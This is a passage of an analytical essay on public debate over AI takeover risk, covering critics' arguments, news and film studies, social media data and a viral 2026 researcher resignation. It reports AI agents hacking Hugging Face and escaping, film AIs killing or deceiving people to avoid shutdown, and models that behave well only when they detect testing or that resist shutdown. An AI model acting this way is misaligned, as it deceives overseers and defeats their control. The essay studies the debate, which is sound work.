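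Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because there are no similar past events or precise models on which to base the probabilities. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore nuclear war. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss takeover as too uncertain, but not to those who think more spending to prevent it would achieve nothing.

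### "The danger is people using AI"

Critics who make this objection expect AI to cause harm because people are careless, greedy or gullible. After the CAIS statement, the roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like his into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean any ordinary human limitation, including poor foresight, selfishness and the failings of organisations.

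1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties involved.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. People already have other good reasons to spend money and effort on reducing those frailties.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
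6. Therefore, there is little need to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues find step 5 unconvincing. Researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to know which frailties matter most, and they can work on both problems.

They also doubt step 1. Several researchers might each work carefully and publish a result that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. A defender can reply that combining the results without checking was careless, which is a kind of frailty. But by that standard almost every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the argument no longer helps us decide which frailties to reduce. People may also be unable to reduce them enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one leading expert must be badly wrong.

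Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best defence of step 5, although they were not responding to this paper. They argue that many protections work regardless of the attacker. Secure hospital computers are harder for both criminals and misaligned AIs to hack, and a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA protects against both. This is a good reason to spend first on shared defences. But some problems arise only when the AI itself is the adversary, such as identifying a model that behaves well because it detects that developers are testing it. Training people to be more careful would not solve that problem, although careful people would be more likely to look for it.

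Someone can worry most about misuse without thinking takeover is unlikely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as separate ways AI could go badly, and any of them could happen alongside the others. For example, a government that used AI to seize power might later lose control of the AI.

### "It distracts from the harm AI does now"

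AI already produces biased decisions, spreads false information and erodes privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday draws attention away from such harms and lets a small group of technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Thorstad has argued that companies use this talk to seem responsible, and politicians to hide their failure to deal with present problems. From these and other critics, Swoboda and colleagues build the Distraction Argument:

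1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages that focus on future risks, and laws aimed at future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

They check each effect in turn and find little support for any of them.

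| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. |
| Executives dominate the debate | They are prominent, but executives in other industries gained similar influence by playing risks down. |
| Companies steer attention to future risks | There is little evidence of this. Google publicly addressed its image generator's biased pictures, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of discouraging staff from reporting safety risks. |
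| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

Even if all four effects were real, step 2 would still need defending, because attention is not a fixed quantity. Worry about one danger can make people more willing to regulate the whole industry. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent takeover, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose between them.

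Their evidence has limits. They point out that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding, but searches and funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Hoes and Gilardi later found in an experiment that reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms, but this doesn't show how talk of extinction affects laws and budgets.

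The most substantial reply from critics is about money and priorities. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. They agree that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other, but they think this fails in practice when funders adopt longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people gives a figure so large that no present harm, including human rights violations, can compete with it.

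This is a good objection to one way of ranking problems, but a person can worry about takeover for the sake of people alive today, as in the charity example, without multiplying anything by trillions. Müller and Spielkamp cite funding figures, such as $336 million from one foundation for AI safety, but these don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. They also suggest that the two concerns are connected, because if AI damages human rights and democracy, governments may become worse at cooperating, and then less able to deal with any threat to humanity's survival.

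The objection that talk of AI takeover distracts from worse problems is about the effects of that talk. If it were entirely correct, people who warn about takeover would have a reason to speak more carefully or to share their funding, but takeover would be no less likely.

### "Extinction talk is marketing"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Such warnings make a company's product sound impressive and the company look responsible. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't, whereas rules about discrimination or energy use would cost it money now. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly complains that technologists compare AI with nuclear dangers but have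 taken it upon themselves to decide how much risk society should accept.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent about takeover risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Warning that a product might kill everyone would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it gives politicians a strong reason to regulate.

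Many of the people giving this warning don't sell AI. Academics and members of civil society signed the CAIS statement alongside the executives, and Hinton said he was leaving Google mainly so he could criticise the industry freely. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. A copy of the list, posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. These employees have a stake in the industry, but slower progress would probably cost them money. Hardly anyone is completely disinterested, though. Nonprofits that warn about extinction, for example, depend on donors who share the worry.

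A speaker's motive affects how strong their warning is as evidence. Suppose you think the chance of takeover is 5%, and a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. You learn nothing from its warning, so your estimate should stay at 5%, not fall. If an independent expert is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it should raise your estimate to about 14%. To conclude that the company is wrong, you would need evidence about the danger itself, just as you would check crime figures before dismissing a burglar alarm salesman's claims about burglary.

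The same applies to people who offer reassurance. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention, and he doubted many futuristic predictions about its abilities. His claims are worth checking because Meta was building AI and had its own reasons to avoid strict rules, but those interests are no reason to think he was wrong.

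## What do news and fiction tell people about AI takeover?

Journalists report warnings about AI takeover, like the CAIS statement, and reassurances, like Clegg's. People have also watched films in which machines turn on their makers. News and films could affect beliefs by making the issue prominent, stressing one aspect of it, or repeating similar plots for years.

### Agenda-setting, framing and cultivation

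Agenda-setting is the idea that the more the media cover an issue, the more important people think it is. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an observation that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. On this view, coverage mainly raises an issue's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind without prompting. Someone who sees ten headlines about extinction may name it as a danger of AI without believing any of them. To confirm this effect, researchers would need to find that concern rises after coverage does, and rises most among people who saw the coverage.

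Framing is the choice of which aspect of a story to stress. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a journalist could accurately write about a careless company or about machines escaping control, and the two stories would leave readers worried about different things. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with interviews with 57 AI professionals, and found that one of the main disputes was over whether an AI is a passive tool or something more like a mind. A reader who has only seen AI described as a tool may dismiss talk of its goals before hearing any argument. The best evidence of framing's effects comes from experiments that give random groups different versions of the same story, since the readers of two newspapers differ in many other ways.

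Cultivation is the gradual effect of seeing similar stories repeatedly. Someone who watches crime dramas every night may come to think that murder is more common than it is. If films cultivate fear of AI, heavy viewers should become more afraid than light viewers over the years, even when researchers compare people of the same age, education and interest in technology.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

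For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI's future, and mark any hopes or fears from a fixed list that it expressed.

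Coverage of AI rose steeply after 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But this fear was rare. The readers marked it 231 times in thirty years, about eight times a year in a newspaper that published roughly 100,000 articles a year.

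Even 231 may be too many, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if at least one of the three readers marked it. They had tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI. It caught every real case they knew of, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Requiring two readers to agree would have avoided the mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases.

The category was also broader than takeover. Its definition gave Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, but the category included a 2009 article on scientists who feared losing control of systems that did everything from "waging war to chatting with customers on the phone".

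### How coverage changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and coverage of AI grew quickly. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) counted 98 articles about AI in six Spanish news outlets in December 2022 and 411 in November 2023.

News coverage also became more negative. Researchers at the University of Málaga built an index of AI anxiety for *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) and applied it to European and American headlines. They found more negative headlines after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) studied the language of news stories and found that warnings took up a much larger share of coverage than before. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers"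 without explaining what they were. Readers of such stories learn that AI is dangerous but not how, which may help explain why so few people in the Rethink Priorities survey mentioned goals or control.

Darker coverage was not necessarily about takeover. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classifies Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed. Most had no central argument about risk, and articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that coverage in three leading American dailies was cautious in tone and focused more on current effects than on speculative futures. The OECD, an international organisation that tracks media reports of AI incidents, observes that these incidents get more attention than they used to but make up a smaller share of AI news.

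*Less hype, more drama*, by researchers at Manchester and Groningen, describes a different pattern, "open-ended technological inevitability", in newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. If readers come to believe that nobody can stop AI's advance, they may overlook the option of not building a superintelligence, which is the most promising of the checkpoints that Swoboda and colleagues discuss.

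### Four narratives about AI

In October 2024, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on the stories people tell about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) and Anthis and colleagues both summarise these narratives.

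| Narrative | Main claim | Attitude to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Future systems could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results | A leading concern |
| Effective accelerationism | Rapid development will help solve global problems, and the risks are minimal | Dismissed |
| Immediate societal risks | Deepfakes, environmental damage and other current harms matter most | A lower priority |
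| Balanced risks | Present and future dangers both deserve attention | One concern among several |

According to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, Gilardi and colleagues warned that narratives may serve commercial or political interests and skew policy and research. They called for studies of how these narratives affect people's beliefs, a question their article did not settle.

### How often does news mention extinction or loss of control?

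The best figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported harm from AI, summarised each harm, and sorted the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand.

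Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 7.24% mentioned existential risks. This category covered human extinction, misaligned AI, and loss of control leading to war. 50.6% mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems and violations of rights. Environmental damage was the least mentioned of the six categories, at 1.86%.

When Allaham and colleagues checked the model's sorting against their own on 1,060 summaries, they found that it had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. Even a few misclassified summaries from larger categories could noticeably inflate a rare one. The model also missed some real cases.

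García-Orosa and colleagues reported a much higher figure for Spain, where 27.7% of statements about AI risk concerned "civilisation and humanity". Most of the difference arises because the two research groups counted different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | Articles on existential risk, among articles reporting a harm | 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues | The same articles, among all the AI articles they collected | About 2.8% |
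| García-Orosa and colleagues | Statements on civilisation and humanity, among 547 that named who or what was at risk | 27.7% |
| García-Orosa and colleagues | Articles containing such a statement, among all 2,705 AI articles | At most 5.6% |

The Spanish category was also broader, since it included disinformation campaigns and espionage. But García-Orosa and colleagues searched only for the word "risk", so they missed any article that described a takeover without using that word. Both studies suggest that in those years a reader could see dozens of articles about AI for every one that mentioned extinction or loss of control.

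Coverage rose and fell with events. The Spanish outlets carried 25 statements about civilisation and humanity in April 2023, 31 in May and 42 in November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. García-Orosa and colleagues connect the May peak with the Center for AI Safety's statement, but that was published on 30 May, so most of the month's coverage probably had other causes.

A news outlet's politics may affect which dangers its readers see. Worldwide, 9.1% of articles about AI harms from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked at 7,893 American articles. On AI safety, right-leaning outlets stressed extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets stressed unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards were easy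 to break. This second contrast is weaker evidence, because the researchers gave examples instead of counting articles, and fewer than 500 of the articles came from outlets they classed as fully right-leaning.

All these studies stopped collecting articles by October 2024, and the news has changed since then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning and a senior colleague publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Writing for a conservative media watchdog, Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that two of the three big American networks were echoing "hysterical fears". Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), in the *Irish Times*, found that the coverage didn't give people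 enough answers.

The share of AI news that mentions extinction was therefore probably higher in autumn 2026 than any of these figures. Some of that news also explains far more of the takeover argument than the CAIS statement does. Axios, for example, told its readers that an autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down.

### What films say about takeover

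In three of the best-known films about AI, people threaten to switch off or replace a machine, and it turns on them.

| Film | What people do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Two astronauts plan to disconnect HAL, their ship's computer | Kills most of the crew |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Operators try to shut down Skynet | Starts a nuclear war |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | An inventor plans to replace Ava, a humanlike robot | Deceives a visitor, helps kill the inventor and escapes |

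Each plot includes something like step 4 of the takeover argument, that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. But the machines also seem to have feelings, and the *Terminator* series is better remembered for its metal skeletons with glowing red eyes. A viewer could easily conclude that takeover requires consciousness, hatred and an army of robots. The argument requires none of these, so someone who rejects it because they are implausible has confused it with the films' plots.

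### Do the *Terminator* films make people afraid?

When a new *Terminator* film came out in 2019, the BBC asked whether it could do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019). The available studies give this idea little support.

In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware used a nationally representative survey of 1,900 American adults to compare people who watched a lot of science fiction with people who watched none. Of the frequent viewers, 67% wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of the non-viewers. This gap runs in the opposite direction from the *Jaws* theory. People who already enjoy technology probably watch more science fiction, so the gap doesn't show that films make people like AI. The question also wasn't about takeover, and a person can want more AI while fearing where it will lead.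 But if films frightened most of their audience, it would be surprising for frequent viewers to be keener on AI.

Researchers reported on the political science site Good Authority that fiction about "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets, had no significant effect on the general public's attitudes to these weapons but a strong effect on those of science fiction fans. Few respondents in their study mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears. But they were judging weapons that armies might buy, which are easier to picture than an AI that takes over.

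*Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5% called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. This is weak evidence that films made them afraid of AI, because films can also reassure, and people often misjudge what has influenced them.

### Do the films make the risk sound like fiction?

The opposite claim is that people dismiss takeover because they have seen it in films. Some commentators encourage them to dismiss it. In the Spanish coverage, García-Orosa and colleagues found Marc Andreessen describing fear of AI as a revival of the myths of Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator. Those myths might explain why the fear is popular, but they are not evidence that it is wrong. Asteroids do hit the Earth, even though many people first heard of asteroid strikes from the film *Armageddon*.

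Ordinary sceptics rarely give science fiction as a reason for their doubts. In the Rethink Priorities survey, only 2.9% of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement mentioned it. Films may still have made AI takeover seem silly to others who didn't say so. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* notes that some news stories about AI appear with a picture of a robot from the *Terminator* films. Such a picture could make a serious warning look like entertainment.

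Both claims could also be true of different people. If a film frightens a quarter of its audience and leads another quarter to scoff, the average level of fear may not change. Researchers could test this by showing random groups the same warning with either a *Terminator* picture or a plain one, then asking how frightening and how realistic they found the warning.

### From stories to beliefs

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by theme, can measure what journalists published but not what readers concluded. It usually can't show who read a story either, and most counts give a front-page article the same weight as one that hardly anybody opened. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so they know little about what subscribers read.

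Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion. As a check, they looked at Reddit comments about AI and found that mentions of losing control had risen there too between 2010 and 2015. The news may have influenced the commenters, but journalists may equally have been following public discussion, or both groups may have been reacting to the same events.

Surveys that compare readers with non-readers have another problem, because people who already fear takeover may be more likely to read about it. Suppose 30 of 100 people already fear takeover, and 60% of them read articles about extinction, compared with 30% of the other 70. Suppose also that the articles change nobody's mind. The 39 readers would include 18 worried people (46%), and the 61 non-readers would include 12 (20%). In a survey, the articles would appear to have more than doubled the share of people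 who fear takeover.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) avoided this problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by randomly assigning people headlines to read instead of asking what they had read. But reading a headline in a survey is very different from watching films for thirty years, so such experiments test framing much better than cultivation.

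## How do warnings and objections spread online?

People who read about AI online usually see other people's reactions along with the news. Researchers can collect thousands of these reactions because they are public and dated, but the collections include only people who chose to write something.

### What Reddit and Twitter users wrote

In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied Reddit discussions of AI that followed the release of ChatGPT. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence", and collected 33,912 comments posted between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023 in 388 subreddits, the separate forums that make up the site. They then used software to group comments with similar meanings, which produced 232 topics.

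The largest topic in the Reddit comments was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments, or about 4% of the total. Job automation had 581 comments. None of the ten largest topics was about takeover or extinction, although those ten covered only 29% of the comments. Many users were debating whether a machine could be conscious, but the argument that AI could take over doesn't require it to be.

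Qi and colleagues also had ChatGPT label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Comments about games and practical uses leaned positive, while those about consciousness, art, jobs and the AI industry leaned negative. On 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand, ChatGPT scored 0.7 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, so it made a fair number of mistakes.

A bigger problem is that "negative" covers opposite opinions. Someone who thinks AI is overrated and someone who thinks it will kill everyone would both count as negative. One commenter, quoted as an example of mistrust, wrote that GPT-4 relays information well but doesn't understand it.

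Anthis and colleagues analysed 1,391,195 tweets about AI that verified accounts posted on Twitter (now X) between January 2018 and 20 April 2023. Their software gave each word a position based on the words that usually appear near it, then looked for clusters. One cluster, which they labelled "Existential Risk", centred on "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users were therefore already discussing takeover before the CAIS statement, and they wrote about utopia in similar contexts. In newspapers, "doomsday" was positioned closer to phrases about campaigns against autonomous weapons.

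A cluster shows which words go together, but not what the writers believed. For example, "AI will wipe out humanity" and "only a fool thinks AI will wipe out humanity" share many words but express opposite views. To find out how people respond to warnings, researchers would need to code each warning and its replies by hand or with a carefully checked language model, much as Rethink Priorities coded its survey answers.

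### Who is missing from the data

Only a small share of readers write comments. The forum r/singularity, which supplied the most comments to Qi and colleagues' Reddit study, had more than 955,000 members, but just 2,674 people wrote those comments, fewer than three for every thousand members. Some commenters were also very active. On r/aiwars, where much of the argument is about AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments, about five each. People with mild opinions have less reason to post, so comments probably make the public seem more passionate than it is.

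The mix of posts people see also differs from the mix people write, because social media platforms tend to promote posts that get a strong reaction, such as those that provoke fear or anger. Suppose that 5 of every 100 posts about AI are alarming, and that a platform shows each of these ten times as often as a calm post. Alarming posts would then make up about a third of the posts people saw, and a researcher who counted only what was written would underestimate how often people see them.

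Some accounts are run by software. Qi and colleagues removed automated comments by looking for repeated patterns, which catches programs that paste the same message everywhere but would miss those that use a language model to word every comment differently. Such programs are now cheap to run. Anthis and colleagues preferred verified accounts partly because they more reliably belonged to real people and organisations, but this left out most ordinary users. A comparison with unverified accounts found similar topics with more noise.

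### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Online arguments often divide people into "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want companies to develop it as fast as possible. Each label combines answers to four questions: whether AI will become extremely capable, whether it could escape human control, whether companies should slow down, and whether governments should make them. Yes-or-no answers to these questions can be combined in 16 ways, and the two labels describe only two of them.

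Four prominent people took noticeably different positions on AI risk in September 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported statements by President Trump and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert set out his position in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), and the science writer Philip Ball set out his in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

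| Person | Could AI cause a catastrophe by itself? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, perhaps soon | Companies should develop AI more slowly |
| Lambert | Extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but smaller disasters are worth debating | People should weigh the risks against the benefits |
| Ball | There is no good evidence for it | Governments urgently need laws against present harms |
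| Trump | No, the idea is a "hoax" | AI needs no guardrail except a strong president |

Ball and Trump both dismiss the risk of AI takeover, but they want opposite things from government. Amodei is hard to label because he fears what AI could do, yet runs a company that builds some of the most capable AI in the world.

Labels also let people judge a claim by who makes it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. These are elite cues, signals from prominent people that others use to form an opinion. Voters may now reject the takeover argument because they trust Trump, or accept it because they dislike him, without considering any of its steps.

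The division isn't entirely partisan, since the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Some critics on the left reject both camps. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

### A resignation on X

All four were speaking during an argument that began with a junior researcher, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), Coxon published seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic that day, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a later post in the thread, he wrote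 that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied 83 minutes after that later post. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate was personal, and he gave no calculation.

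Other researchers joined in over the next day, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* two years earlier, also backed Coxon, confirming that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. This describes what researchers believe, so it doesn't contradict his criticism of their arguments.

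News organisations picked up the story quickly. By the following morning, Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) had reported both the resignation and Hubinger's reply. That afternoon, MPR News published an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That evening, Coxon told CNN he was less afraid of current models than of companies using AI to make AI more intelligent. On the BBC, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate.

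Company leaders responded at the weekend. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He was worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. Paddo quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, also supported slowing down and asked for government help with international coordination.

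Trump responded on Monday to the thread, which a little-known researcher had posted six days earlier. In a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". The same day, he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

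### How many people did it reach?

Two view counts circulated because they referred to different posts. The post about AI killing "us all" had 24.1 million views when Zeteo copied it on 10 September. The opening post, in which Coxon announced his resignation, had passed 150 million views the same day and reached 169 million by 13 September.

A view on X means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views, so 169 million views doesn't mean that 169 million people read it. Very few of the people who saw it responded, according to the figures in Zeteo's article.

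| Post | Views | Replies | Likes | Views per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, "kill us all" | 24.1 million | 1,320 | 119,000 | About 18,000 |
| Hubinger | 40.2 million | 4,660 | 57,100 | About 8,600 |
| Wang | 2.01 million | 846 | 22,200 | About 2,400 |
| Wolfe | 506,000 | 82 | 1,490 | About 6,200 |

Coxon's post drew about one reply for every 18,000 views, so the replies are a poor guide to public opinion. People who reply may also hold different views from people who like a post. Hubinger's post drew about eight replies for every 100 likes, while Coxon's drew about one. People on X often reply to disagree, so Hubinger's precise figure may have provoked more argument than Coxon's general warning. They may also have been asking him questions, which could only be checked by reading the replies. A survey would be needed to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

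### Why did it spread so far?

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists similar warnings that came before Coxon's, often from more senior people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in two days.

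Lambert thinks Coxon's warning spread because the public had become more receptive, and that the warning itself was no different from earlier ones. People had been giving warnings for years without reaching anyone outside the field. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, AI made headlines with results in mathematics, and more people began to think that they should pay attention. On this view, Coxon had no idea what effect his warning would have.

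Other journalists suggest more reasons why the warning spread. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, mentions worry about jobs and about the electricity data centres use. She also thinks the hack gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly argues that an old message reached a more fearful audience.

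Coxon's audience need not have been much more afraid than Leike's. Suppose 500,000 people see a post at first, and their sharing brings in a second group 92% as large, with each later group 92% as large as the one before. The post ends up with about 6 million views, roughly what Leike's got. If each group is instead 99.7% as large as the one before, the post ends up with about 167 million views, roughly what Coxon's got. An 8% rise in people's tendency to share a post can therefore multiply its reach more than 25 times. Real sharing is messier, but the example shows why a huge difference in views is weak evidence of a huge difference in fear.

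Lambert's explanation fits the timing of the two earlier resignations, which both came before the hack. It fits less well with the July letter in which AI company employees asked for slower progress. The employees wrote it after the agents had escaped, and they included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but Lichtenberg finds that politicians responded to it far less than to Coxon. So a prepared audience probably doesn't fully explain the response to Coxon.

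Coxon's story may have helped his post spread, since a young man giving up his job because he thinks everyone might die is easier to retell than a letter about "pacing". Hubinger's reply may also have helped, because it was harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee once a senior researcher who still worked at Anthropic had agreed with him. Lichtenberg and Forlini both consider this important. But Hubinger's post also spread because Coxon's had, so it's hard to say how much each helped the other.

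Lambert and others say that fear sells. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, told Ball that such warnings always get huge coverage because they appeal to primal fears. This may explain why warnings spread better than reassurances, but not why Coxon's warning spread so much further than Sharma's, which was also frightening.

Sacks and his podcast co-hosts offered a more sinister explanation, that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and to the threat from open-source AI. There was some preparation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert also suspects, without direct evidence, that Coxon asked AI safety groups to share his posts. He calls this opportunistic and normal, and doubts anyone involved expected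 the result. That seems right, since campaigners arrange publicity for many announcements that hardly anybody notices. The preparation therefore can't explain why this one reached so many people.

Coxon's warning probably spread much further than Leike's because the audience was more receptive and Coxon's colleagues quickly supported it. But we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed, and luck may have played a large part. If Lambert is right about the audience, later warnings from other people should also spread much further than Leike's.

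### Three critics of the warning

Several columnists thought the panic was foolish. Ball wrote two pieces, the second a longer essay for *Prospect*. The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) attacked both the researchers and the press in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) wrote *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* to reassure readers who had sent her anxious messages. The table sorts the columnists' main objections by type; Tenbarge's come from the free opening of her column.

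| Type of objection | Ball | Bode | Tenbarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Alarm can work as salesmanship | The researchers spoke up only after years of making money | Companies use fear to create hype and influence regulation |
| Expertise | Working in the industry makes people less reliable | The researchers lack the experience and credentials | Coxon was at Anthropic for a few months at most |
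| Evidence | Hubinger's figure came out of thin air | Nobody has substantiated the claim | The warnings are based on "literally nothing" |
| How AI works | People could have switched off the agents that hacked Hugging Face | Software isn't close to human awareness, and the hacking software did what it was programmed to do | None |
| Other harms | Fraud, deepfakes and copyright violations | Denied health care and attacks on organised labour | Pollution, fake nude images and disinformation |
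| Responsibility | Talk of AI going "rogue" hides a company's choices | The real problem is bad people and broken regulators | None |

Of these 16 objections, three concern the speakers' motives, another three their expertise, and only two how AI works, though another reader might sort them differently. Similarly, in the Rethink Priorities survey, very few people who disagreed with the CAIS statement gave reasons that depend on how AI works. However, motives and expertise were not among that survey's themes.

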